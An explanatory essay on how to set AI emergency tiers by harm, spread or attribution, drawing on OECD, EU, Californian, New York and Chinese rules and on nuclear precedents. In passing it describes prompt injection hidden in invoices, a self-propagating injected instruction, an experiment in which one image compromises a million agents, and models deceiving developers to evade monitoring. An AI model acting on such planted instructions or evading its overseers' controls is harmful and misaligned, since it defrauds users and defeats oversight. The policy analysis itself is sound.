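# Defining AI emergency tiers by severity, spread or strength of evidence

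## What an emergency tier is and what can trigger one

An AI emergency tier is a declared level of alarm about a live situation involving an AI system. Each level allows a set of responses, for example closer monitoring at the bottom of the scale, restricted deployment in the middle and shutdown at the top. Older fields have similar scales, such as the emergency classes for nuclear plants and the numbered phases the World Health Organization had for pandemic influenza. Governments and companies have only begun to write such scales for AI, and they have not settled what should move a situation from one level to another. The trigger could be the harm done so far, the number of places where the affected system runs, or the strength of the evidence that an AI system rather than a person caused the trouble. Nuclear plants use a fourth kind of trigger, a list of observable conditions set in advance.

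In the first hours of an emergency, the people in charge usually have partial logs, conflicting reports and a guess about what happens next. A tier summarizes all of this as a single level, which determines what they may or must do. For example, an engineer who normally has no authority to switch off a product may be allowed or required to do so once her company declares level three. A tier leaves out information, so two situations at the same level can differ in almost every detail, but it means nobody has to argue from scratch about each measure while the situation is still changing. A trigger is the fact or finding that moves a situation from one tier to another. If the trigger involves a measured quantity, such as the number of firms affected, the threshold is the value that quantity must reach.

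### Live tiers, later ratings and risk tiers for models

Emergency tiers are easy to confuse with severity ratings, which investigators assign after an event, and with risk tiers, which developers assign to a model before any event occurs.

A severity rating serves statistics, comparison and learning. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out categories of this kind for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) to use in a common reporting framework and in its AI Incidents Monitor. An analyst filing a case for such a monitor can wait for the casualty figures and the vendor's own account, but whoever declares an emergency tier must decide sooner and will sometimes choose a level that the later rating does not support. The declaration has to be judged on what people knew at the time, so a different later rating does not by itself make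 it a mistake.

Risk tiers describe a model, whether or not anything has happened. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) define them as categories based on expected harm, each with mitigations that the developer has chosen in advance. In their illustration, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. They want developers to repeat the classification at set points, from before the main training run to after release. A model in the highest tier may never be involved in an emergency, though one with modest capabilities can be if it controls a critical pump.

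The terminology adds to the confusion. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2025) discusses emergencies throughout, but its main recommendation is that developers commit to safety measures that apply once a model crosses a threshold of dangerous capability. Such a threshold defines a risk tier, not an emergency tier. An emergency tier is closer to a fire alarm, while the paper compares its own focus to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

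### Severity, spread and attribution confidence

Severity is how bad the harm is, in deaths, injuries, financial losses, lost services or violated rights. Spread is how many users, copies, organisations or countries the affected AI system or fault reaches, whether or not it has caused harm yet. Attribution confidence covers how likely it is, given the evidence, that an AI system caused the event, and in what sense it did.

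Severity and spread overlap in practice. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) defines severity by how many people an event affects and how badly, so a more widespread event counts as more severe. This works well enough once people have been harmed, but less well for a fault that is present in ten thousand installations and has not yet caused harm. It is clearer to count people already harmed under severity and people only exposed under spread.

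*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing definitions of an AI incident differ on whether the AI system must be the proximate cause of the harm or may be only a contributing factor. It adds that public reporting alone seldom reveals the exact causes.

The three criteria can put the same incident in very different tiers, as an invented case shows. Three thousand firms in twenty countries use the same AI agent to pay their suppliers' invoices. One Saturday, forty of them notice payments going to the wrong accounts. The losses total $60,000, most of which the banks expect to recover. The logs are equally consistent with a fault in last week's update and with a criminal hiding instructions to the agent in the text of an invoice.

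On a four-level scale, an official who looks only at severity would declare level one, if anything. An official who looks at spread might declare level three, because all three thousand firms run the same agent. An official who wants to be confident that the AI is at fault would declare nothing yet. Even a full investigation might not satisfy that last official, because if a criminal did plant the instructions, the agent still made the payments, and someone has to decide whether that counts as an AI cause.

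### False alarms and late alarms

A trigger can fire when it should not. For example, a vendor might suspend an AI agent, causing three thousand firms to pay their suppliers late, and then find that the fault affects only forty customers with an unusual configuration. A trigger can also fail to fire, or fire too late for the responses to help. With the same evidence, whoever sets the threshold can usually reduce one error only by increasing the other. Lowering the threshold from a hundred affected firms to ten catches more real emergencies early but also causes more false alarms.

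Simple decision theory gives a rule for where to draw the line. Let *p* be the probability that the situation is a real emergency, *C* the cost of a response that proves needless, and *L* the net loss that the response would prevent if the emergency is real. Responding has the better expected result when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

Suppose that in the invoice case *L* is $20 million for either of two responses. Extra monitoring at $200,000 is worth it once *p* passes about 1%, while suspending the agent everywhere, at a cost of $20 million, is worth it only above 50%. A good reason to have several tiers instead of a single alarm is that cheap measures can start on weak evidence while expensive ones are held back until the evidence is stronger. The same arithmetic favours early triggers for catastrophes. If *L* were $20 billion, the suspension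 would be worth it at a probability of about 0.1%. The formula does not help anyone estimate *p* or *L* during an incident.

Better evidence can reduce both false alarms and missed emergencies, but it takes time to collect, and waiting for it can make the alarm too late. False alarms can also lead responders to miss real emergencies by using up their attention. Gomez and colleagues similarly argue that too broad a definition of an incident may overwhelm reporting and response systems with events that need no coordinated action, while too narrow a definition may leave out events in which AI played a material part but was not the proximate cause.

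### Incidents, hazards, emergencies and crises

How early a scale can give warning depends on whether its lowest level requires harm, and the OECD's terms divide on exactly this point. An AI incident is an event, or series of events, in which harm results, directly or indirectly, from the way people developed or used an AI system or from a malfunction in it. The harm may be to health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to human rights and certain legal protections, or to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Near misses therefore count as hazards. The OECD then grades both by severity:

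| Level of harm | Harm has occurred | Harm could plausibly occur |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the listed harms | AI incident | AI hazard |
| Death, serious harm to health, property, communities or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious violation of rights | Serious AI incident | Serious AI hazard |
| Disruption of a community or society that may test or exceed its capacity to cope | AI disaster | Serious AI hazard |

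These definitions cover intentional misuse and financial loss, so the invoice case would be an AI incident even if a criminal wrote the instructions. Small incidents can accumulate into a serious one. A disaster may be "immediate and localised", so an event can fall into the gravest category without spreading across countries. But Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to decide what is serious, and their terms rank events without a numerical threshold that an official on duty could check.

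Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, goes further and defines an incident without mentioning harm. Before releasing a frontier model, its provider would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose national security risks in public use. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that argument. For example, a provider might claim that its model cannot help a technical user without security expertise to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. If such a user then got that help, the provider would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it, even if no attack had followed. This test can identify an incident before any harm occurs, but ranking incidents would require another criterion.

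The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, has a set of ranked levels that is closer to an emergency scale. Gomez and colleagues summarise it from a 2025 work by Nguyen. An AI incident is limited in scope, contained without widespread spillover, and recoverable. An AI emergency is a faster-moving, more urgent threat that requires immediate national or even international intervention. An AI crisis is a disruption that causes large-scale harm, often across borders or sectors.

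Each rung of the ladder uses a different mix of criteria. The bottom rung is defined by spread and whether people can undo the damage, and the top rung by severity and spread. The middle rung is defined by speed and the need for intervention, which is awkward because officials would consult the ladder to decide whether to intervene. No rung includes attribution confidence, which implies that an AI system is already known to be responsible. The invoice case is hard to place because the damage is small and recoverable, but the agent is running in twenty countries and nobody has yet contained the fault.

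### What governments and companies had adopted by late 2026

China has gone furthest in planning for AI emergencies. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for monitoring and prevention. The Strategist, the commentary site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, calls China the first country to prepare explicitly for AI incidents at the national level. In September 2025 the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, adopted an emergency response guide for generative AI services. The guide has ten categories of incident and, according to Zhang and colleagues, four levels of severity.

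The criteria include the importance of the affected services and data and the seriousness of business losses, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). The December 2024 draft also counted social harm, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on TC260 guide on generated artificial intelligence service security*. Under the final guide, providers prepare measures for each category and level in advance. They report incidents of Level 3 and above immediately and lower ones through a routine procedure, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*.

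Those levels change what people must do during an event, so this is a real emergency scale, based mainly on severity. Its scope is narrower than the grouping with earthquakes suggests. Zhang and colleagues judge that China's current AI rules deal mostly with harmful content and security breaches, and much less with preventing catastrophe.

The accord that six AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the launch to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. A company's internal controls could include an emergency scale, but none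 of the reported commitments is one. European and Californian rules set deadlines for reporting incidents, which also differs from declaring a level of alarm.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, July 2025) found no consistent approach to escalation in AI companies' published safety frameworks. It also found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident, in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI, should trigger an emergency response. A company may have written an internal scale since then without publishing it.

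There was even less guidance for incidents between countries. In April 2026 Gomez and colleagues wrote that no operational criteria existed for deciding when an AI incident warrants escalation beyond national handling, and proposed a framework whose three outcomes are escalation, alert or no action. In September the United States proposed to China a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China* (2026). Within days both governments announced that they had agreed to establish a bilateral channel. Their statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House refers to "SI incidents", for super intelligence, and the Chinese text to "AI incidents".

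The White House fact sheet does not define either kind of incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), so each government can decide for itself when an event warrants a call. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, welcomed the dialogue but warned that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", so a common emergency scale seems some way off. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the channel as a plan, this time for rapid warnings about serious AI incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*.

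## The case for ranking AI emergencies by harm done

Harm is the reason anyone wants an emergency scale. A fault that reaches three thousand firms matters because it might cost them money or leave their suppliers unpaid. If it could never hurt anyone, it would need only routine repair, however far it had spread. Responders want to know whether an AI system caused an event mainly so that they can stop the damage. An official who ranks emergencies by severity is therefore measuring what she cares about, while spread and confidence that an AI system was the cause are only indirect evidence of it.

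Ranking emergencies by severity also keeps responses in proportion. Shutting down an AI system can hurt people too, for example if a hospital uses it to sort incoming patients or a bank uses it to block fraud. An official who knows that a fault has killed two patients, and may kill more, can weigh those deaths against the harm from the longer waits a shutdown would cause. She can't make that comparison if she knows only that the system runs in twenty countries.

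Governments would respond to an AI emergency with the same ambulances, engineers and money they use for other disasters, so they may have to choose between responding to an AI failure and a flood. They already measure floods by deaths and damage, and measuring AI failures the same way would let officials compare the two. A count of running copies of an AI system would not, because floods have no equivalent measure. Zhang and colleagues expect an AI catastrophe to cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. They find this consistent with the top tier of China's relief plan for natural disasters and with California's legal definition of catastrophic risk.

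A scale based on harm is also hard to dismiss as alarmist. People disagree about how dangerous AI is, so an official who declares a high level based on a forecast will persuade only those who already shared her worries. A count of the injured does not depend on whether someone believes models might escape human control. Sceptics can check it against hospital records, and a vendor will find it harder to dispute than a prediction. If level three always means that people have been hurt, the public has less reason to ignore it.

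### How current laws use harm

Existing laws on AI incidents set reporting duties, not levels of alarm, but they show how legislators turn harm into a test.

The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online text of the definitions in the EU AI Act, describes a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
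- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A single death or serious injury is enough under the Act, which does not define "serious". The Commission tried to clarify the term in draft guidance in September 2025. According to DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025), serious harm to health could include a hospital stay or the temporary impairment of a bodily function. Harm to property would be serious if the owner could no longer use it for its intended purpose. These tests are workable for someone with a medical or surveyor's report, but an official may have neither in the first hours of an event.

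The Act sets deadlines for high-risk systems, a class that depends on what people use a system for. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models can instead sign a voluntary code with its own deadlines. The table compares the European Commission's *Article 73* with the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025):

| Event | High-risk systems (AI Act) | General-purpose models with systemic risk (Code) |
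|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement of EU law protecting individuals' interests | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |

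These deadlines are maximums, and the Act requires a report sooner if the provider establishes a likely causal link between the system and the incident. The deadline for high-risk systems runs from when the provider or the user organisation learns of the incident, while the deadline for signatories of the Code runs from when they learn that their model was involved, which may be much later. After the initial report, the Code requires updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

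The deadlines are in an odd order if they are meant to follow severity, since a wrecked substation with no casualties must be reported within two days but a death within ten. A plausible reason is that fast reporting can do more good after the substation is wrecked, because other grid operators may be running the same system, while nothing can reverse a death. Similarly, for emergency tiers, harm that has already happened adds nothing to *L*, the loss that a response would prevent, although it is often good evidence that more harm is coming.

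The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, did not change the definition of a serious incident but delayed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules will apply from December 2027 for listed uses such as biometric identification, and from August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. Because the reporting duty for high-risk systems applies only to systems in that class, the delay in effect postpones it too.

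*California SB 53* (2025) sets a much higher threshold for catastrophe. It covers frontier models, which it defines as broadly capable models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

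Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk

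Only the deception clause can apply before anyone has suffered harm. A shorter, 24-hour deadline applies to incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, but only if they already qualify as critical safety incidents. The consequences are clearest when someone steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. If someone steals the weights of a dangerous model in California, the developer has no duty to report it under the theft clause until the theft leads to an injury. A signatory of the EU's Code would have five days to report the same theft. The California legislature wrote in its findings that it wanted authorities to hear promptly of "ongoing and emerging risks", but the harm requirement can delay reports of stolen weights.

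New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. According to Zhang and colleagues, large developers must publish how they check their models for catastrophic risk and must report safety incidents within 72 hours, a fifth of the time California normally allows. The law also set up an agency called DIGIT to monitor incidents and enforce the rules (Matias and Zhang, 2026, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*). The bill that the legislature first passed, in June 2025, set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, and later amendments brought the text closer to California's. Nothing about AI makes either California's 50 or New York's original 100 the right number, but a threshold chosen by legislators has the advantage that everyone can see afterwards whether an event crossed it.

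### A five-level scale for past incidents

Reporting laws mostly set a threshold for which events qualify, but an emergency scale needs several grades. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* has five levels, from Negligible to Catastrophic, for each of 13 types of harm, including physical harm, property damage, financial loss and violations of human rights. The tracker uses it to rate every case in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. Ten of the harm types come from an earlier taxonomy by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. The tracker's team added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's ability to know what is true) and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

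A language model rates each incident by reading the reports on it. The team found that the model agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. This is encouraging for grading incidents quickly and in large numbers. But severity can be only so objective, since two experts with the same reports will sometimes choose different levels.

The tracker's team says the scale rates individual incidents, so it cannot capture harms that build up across many events, such as the loss of jobs to AI. Gomez and colleagues see the same weakness in rules that assess incidents one at a time, and give large-scale manipulation and psychological harm as examples. A chatbot that slightly worsens the mood of ten million people might never produce an incident above the lowest level.

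Two other features would cause trouble for an official using the scale during a live event. The Negligible level includes incidents with no reported harm of the type in question. This is sensible for statistics, but few harms are reported early in an emergency, so almost every event would start at the bottom, however serious it was. The scale also produces 13 ratings, while an emergency tier is a single level. The simplest fix is to use the highest rating, so that averaging doesn't obscure a severe harm of one type. This assumes that Catastrophic financial loss and Catastrophic physical harm deserve the same response.

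California's law contains a similar assumption. If 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in damage are equivalent thresholds, each casualty corresponds to $20 million, and a death counts the same as a serious injury. The legislature need not have meant this as an exchange rate, but any severity scale that covers several kinds of harm has to compare them, and people who agree on every fact of an incident can still disagree about how. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) identifies a related problem in Europe, which is that the threshold for a serious incident is difficult to assess uniformly, particularly for high-risk systems. Harm to rights is probably the hardest to assess, because a court may have to decide whether a breach has occurred.

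### Fukushima and the late arrival of harm

The main objection to ranking by harm is that harm often arrives, or becomes known, too late for the ranking to help. The best-known example comes from the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which the International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced in 1990. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below it. Raters consider the effects on people and the environment, the damage to radiological barriers inside the plant, and the failure of safety provisions.

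An earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant on 11 March 2011. The next day Japan's nuclear regulator gave the accident a provisional rating of 4, which means an accident with local consequences. It raised the rating to 5 on 18 March and to 7, the level of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, on 12 April. By then the regulator had estimated the total radioactive release at 370,000 terabecquerels of iodine-131 or its equivalent, and a second government body had estimated it at 630,000. Both figures were far above the threshold for level 7, which is in the tens of thousands. Most of the material had escaped in March, so the final increase in the rating reflected better estimates far more than new damage.

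The government did not base the Fukushima evacuation on the INES rating, which came much too late for that. On the first evening it ordered people within 3 kilometres of the plant to leave, and by the second it had extended the zone to 20 kilometres. INES is meant to tell the public how serious an event is, and plants and governments use other criteria to decide on protective action. The slow rating therefore did not delay the response, but it does show how long a competent regulator can take to establish the severity of a large accident, even with instruments that measure radiation directly.

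The size of the radioactive release, a measurable quantity that experts know to be dangerous, put Fukushima at level 7. The rating did not depend on confirmed injuries from radiation. The Japanese government first attributed a death to radiation from the accident in 2018, that of a worker who had lung cancer. A scale that counted only confirmed radiation deaths would have ranked Fukushima far lower, and might still do so today.

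The delay may be longer for AI, because the organisation that first notices trouble often cannot see the harm. Gomez and colleagues point out that a developer who discovers the theft of model weights cannot see what the thief does next. If escalation requires confirmed harm, the alarm may come only after severe and irreversible damage has spread. Anyone can download openly released models and run them elsewhere, so their developers have trouble observing incidents at all, as Matias and Zhang note. The wording of the EU AI Act can add to the delay, because it counts a disruption of critical infrastructure as a serious incident only if it is irreversible, which nobody may know while engineers are still trying to restore the power.

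A simple model shows how much a delay can matter if harm grows quickly. Suppose that losses double every *d* hours and investigators need *t* hours to confirm them. When the confirmed losses reach a threshold *H*, the actual losses are

*H* × 2^(*t*/*d*)

If losses double every 12 hours and take two days to confirm, actual losses are 16 times the confirmed figure. An official who declares an emergency at $1 million in confirmed losses does so when actual losses are $16 million, and if shutting the system down takes another day, the total reaches $64 million. She could lower the threshold to $62,500, so that she declares an emergency when actual losses are about $1 million. But that threshold is close to the $60,000 that the forty firms lost in the invoice case, and to the cost of many ordinary software faults that never grow, so it would produce many false alarms. The problem is much smaller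 when harm grows slowly. If losses double once a month, a two-day delay makes a difference of about 5%.

### Ranking by expected harm

Defenders of severity have a good reply, which is that a scale can rank the harm that officials expect as well as the harm they have confirmed. The EU AI Act already has the necessary concept, since it defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. It just does not use it in the definition of a serious incident. With several possible outcomes, expected harm is the sum of each outcome's harm multiplied by its probability:

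*E* = *p*₁*h*₁ + *p*₂*h*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*h*ₙ

In the invoice case, an analyst might estimate an 85% chance that the trouble stops at the $60,000 already lost, a 14% chance that it spreads to more customers and costs $5 million, and a 1% chance that criminals are about to empty accounts at every firm, for $500 million. Expected harm is then about $5.75 million, nearly a hundred times the confirmed loss, and an official could reasonably place the event a tier or two higher than the confirmed figure suggests. Ranking by expected harm lets officials respond to a stolen model or a spreading fault before anyone has been hurt, while still ranking events by what matters.

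But using expected harm gives up much of the objectivity. Of the $5.75 million, $5 million comes from the outcome with a 1% chance, and nobody could establish that probability on a Saturday with partial logs. With the same evidence, a second analyst who thinks it is 0.1% would put the expected harm at about $1.25 million, and a third who thinks it is 3% would put it at almost $16 million. Estimates would vary even more for catastrophes, because there are few past cases from which to estimate a frequency. Anyone who suspects alarmism can now dispute the probability, which is the kind of argument that counting the injured was supposed to avoid.

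Whoever supplies the estimate may also have a stake in it. A vendor that will lose revenue from a suspension has a reason to understate the chance of the worst outcome, while an agency that fears blame for a disaster has a reason to overstate it. Later events will not show who was right either. If officials suspend the agent and nothing further happens, the suspension may have prevented a $500 million theft, or there may have been no theft to prevent. Weather forecasters can show that it rains on about 30% of the days when they predict a 30% chance of rain, but checking the estimates of people who declare AI emergencies in the same way would take many emergencies.

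Officials can avoid some of the damage by publishing the confirmed harm next to the expected harm, so that nobody mistakes a forecast for a count, and by explaining which outcome accounts for most of the estimate. An agency can also agree beforehand on which observations justify a high estimate, which leaves less to argue about when an emergency occurs.

INES compromises by also rating events in which safety provisions failed but no harm followed. The rating depends on how much protection was left and cannot exceed level 3. This cap reserves the accident levels for events with actual consequences, such as a damaged reactor core or a release of radioactive material, which helps the public trust those levels. A similar cap for AI would keep a stolen model that could help build a biological weapon in the lower half of the scale until somebody used it. Without a cap, officials could declare the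 highest tier on an estimate alone. They would then have to defend a shutdown that might cost billions with a probability that other experts, looking at the same logs, put ten times lower.

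## The case for ranking by how widely the affected system is deployed

An official who ranks an emergency by spread can start from a count, whereas ranking it by expected harm means defending a probability that nobody can check. In the invoice case, the vendor could learn from its customer list within minutes that three thousand firms ran the agent, long before anyone knew how much money was missing. The same is true of some real attacks. In the SolarWinds campaign, according to Gomez and colleagues, intruders had access for about fourteen months before anyone discovered them, and compromised software updates reached roughly 18,000 organisations. Listing who installed an update is much easier than working out what the intruders read or copied at each organisation.

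Spread also gives an early indication of how hard a fault will be to contain. A hospital can switch off its own faulty software, but a fault that has reached twenty countries may need action from twenty governments, some of them slow or unwilling. International nuclear law already uses a similar test. A convention adopted five months after the Chernobyl accident requires a state to notify the International Atomic Energy Agency of any accident whose radioactive effects could cross a border, however mild it is at home.

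Shared models make the case stronger. Suppose three thousand firms each build their own payment agent, and each agent has a 1% chance of developing a serious fault in a given year. About thirty will fail that year, almost certainly fewer than fifty. If the firms all use the same agent, with the same 1% chance, the average is still thirty failures a year, but in most years there are none and in about one year in a hundred there are three thousand. In July 2024 a single faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers. The first few failures of a shared system are therefore evidence that all the other copies are at risk, while forty failures among separately built agents would be little evidence about the rest.

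### Exposure and propagation

"How widely the system is deployed" can mean exposure or propagation. Exposure is the number of people, firms or copies that the fault could affect now. Propagation is the spread of the fault, the stolen weights or the harmful behaviour to new places. A defective update that the vendor has withdrawn may have an exposure of millions but no propagation. Stolen weights on one criminal's server have almost no exposure on the first day, but they could be on a thousand servers by the end of the week. Wide exposure calls for warnings and repairs, while propagation calls for blocking the route, which is much more useful on the first day than on the fifth.

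Other fields measure spread directly. Epidemiologists estimate the effective reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects, and an outbreak grows when it is above 1. Security teams track breakout time, which is how long an intruder takes to move from a first foothold into the wider network. AI has no established equivalent, and Gomez and colleagues say it is unclear how well these measures would carry over. They also find that neither the EU AI Act nor California's SB 53 makes an incident reportable because of how it is spreading. The Act does require providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess how risks could spread, and it makes cross-border spread of such risks a reason for EU-level coordination. But these rules apply to models and their providers, not to individual incidents.

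Officials who consider only how widely a system is used can misjudge how hard it would be to contain. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can switch it off for hundreds of millions of users in an afternoon, but nobody can recall an openly released model from two hundred private computers. A better measure of that difficulty is how many organisations would have to act, and in how many countries.

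### Four types of propagation

Gomez and colleagues distinguish four types of propagation, which differ in how easily anyone can count what is affected. In supply-chain propagation, everything built on a shared model, dataset or component inherits its fault. The CrowdStrike outage spread this way, and so would a bad update to the invoice agent. The vendor can usually estimate the exposure by tracing which customers and products depend on the component.

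Capability propagation means that the harmful ability itself moves to new places. Someone might steal a model's weights or publish a prompt that defeats its safeguards. People who copy the weights or the prompt don't appear on any customer list, so an official has to guess how many there are.

Harm can also come from the way systems interact, even if none of them is faulty. The paper calls this emergent propagation. In the Flash Crash of 2010, one large sell order interacted with many similar trading algorithms, and the cascade briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value within fifteen minutes. Those algorithms were far simpler than current AI agents, but agents that trade or set prices could react to one another in the same way. Everyone in the market would be exposed, including people who had never used an AI system.

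The fourth type, "rate of propagation versus rate of control", applies when a problem spreads faster than anyone can contain it. The paper cites an experiment by Gu and colleagues (2024) in which one doctored image could compromise up to a million AI agents, because each compromised agent passed it to its neighbours. The time this takes grows only with the logarithm of the number of agents. If the number of compromised agents doubled with every round of messages, it would reach a million in twenty rounds, whereas governments take hours or days to coordinate.

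This last type is a comparison that applies to any of the other three, and the framework's list of pathways leaves it out. It may be the most useful type for setting a tier, since a slow leak and a fast one through the same route need different responses. One incident can also involve several types. Thieves who steal a model's weights spread a capability, and if they sell a product built on those weights, its customers are exposed to its flaws.

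### How many doublings a harm threshold costs

A simple model shows what an official gains by acting on spread. The harm to expect from a fault is

*E* = *N* × *f* × *h*

where *N* is the number of affected copies, *f* the chance that a copy fails and *h* the average harm per failure. Suppose criminals write an instruction that makes any AI agent that reads it send the same instruction to agents at other firms. Each affected agent also has a 1% chance of paying the criminals, and the average payment is $5,000. The expected harm is then $50 per copy, which comes to $5,000 for a hundred copies and $1 million for 20,000.

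Now let the number of affected copies start at one and double every 12 hours. An official with a spread threshold of 100 copies declares an emergency after a little over three days. If she waits for $1 million in losses, she declares it after about seven days and has 20,000 copies to clean up. The number of doublings lost by waiting is

*k* = log₂(*H* / (*S* × *f* × *h*))

where *H* is the harm threshold and *S* the spread threshold. Here *k* is about 7.6, or nearly four days. If investigators also need two days to confirm the losses, that adds four doublings, and the number of affected copies reaches 320,000.

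The delay is longest for faults that rarely do damage. If one copy in 10,000 made a payment instead of one in 100, losses would not reach $1 million until the instruction had spread to 2 million copies. The delay would then be more than 14 doublings, or about a week.

With the early alarm, the official would be asking firms to switch off their agents over an expected loss of $5,000, which only the prospect of further growth could justify. At 100 copies, the expected number of payments is one, and there is a 37% chance that nobody has lost anything. If only three thousand firms run agents that would obey the instruction, the expected loss can never exceed $150,000, and the event would rightly never reach a $1 million threshold. So the official needs to know both the doubling time, which determines how long she has to act, and the total exposure, which limits the expected loss.

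The model also assumes there is time to act. NotPetya, a cyberattack that caused more than $10 billion in damage worldwide, hit systems across shared infrastructure almost simultaneously, so defenders had no time to watch it grow. In such a case, a high count can speed up repairs but comes too late to limit the spread.

### How European and Chinese rules count spread

Financial regulators in the European Union already use numerical thresholds for spread. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to report major computer incidents, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) defines "major". The incident must have affected a critical service and must usually cross at least two of six thresholds. Two of the six measure spread:

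- more than 10% of the clients using the service, or more than 100,000 clients (shares of transactions and of trading counterparties can also count)
- an impact in two or more member states

The other four thresholds concern duration, data losses, damage to reputation, and costs above €100,000. A malicious intrusion that affects critical services and may lead to data loss counts as major without having to meet a second threshold.

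Spread alone can therefore make an incident major if it affects a critical service. If a bank's payment service fails for 100,001 customers in France and Belgium, the incident is major even if no customer loses money. The Commission added the absolute figure mainly for large firms, where an incident can affect many clients without reaching 10% of them.

DORA counts only clients who could not use the service or were otherwise harmed by the incident, so it measures how far a disruption has reached and leaves out people who were only exposed. The regulation comes closer to measuring exposure with "significant cyber threats", which firms may report voluntarily. A threat can qualify partly because it would cross the client or country threshold if it materialised, but it must also be highly probable.

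A firm must also treat two or more small incidents as one major incident if they occur within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together pass the test. This rule would help with an AI fault that keeps recurring at one bank. But each firm counts only its own incidents, so forty firms that each lost one payment to the same faulty agent might never report anything.

China's scheme for reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, sorts them into four levels. It is separate from the guide for generative AI services described earlier, but an AI fault that damaged a network or its data could qualify because the scheme covers harm from software defects as well as attacks (China Law Library, *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, English translation). An annex sets quantitative indicators for each level, as the regulator confirmed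 in answers to journalists reprinted in Huanqiu's *《国家网络安全事件报告管理办法》答记者问* (2025). The table gives some of the minimums listed in *「サイバーセキュリティ法（2025年改正）」および「国家サイバーセキュリティインシデント報告管理弁法」の要点整理と対応策* (2026), a guide from JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency.

| Indicator | Major | Serious | Particularly serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| People whose personal data leaks | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
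| Reposts of illegal or harmful content after an attack on a website or platform | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Views of such content | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| Complete outage of critical information infrastructure | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 6 hours |
| Direct economic loss | 5 million yuan | 20 million yuan | 100 million yuan |

The top level also includes events that affect more than half of a province's population or disrupt transport and utilities for more than 10 million people, according to Mondaq's *China's new cyber incident reporting rules*. Events below "major" fall into the lowest level, "general", and do not have to be reported.

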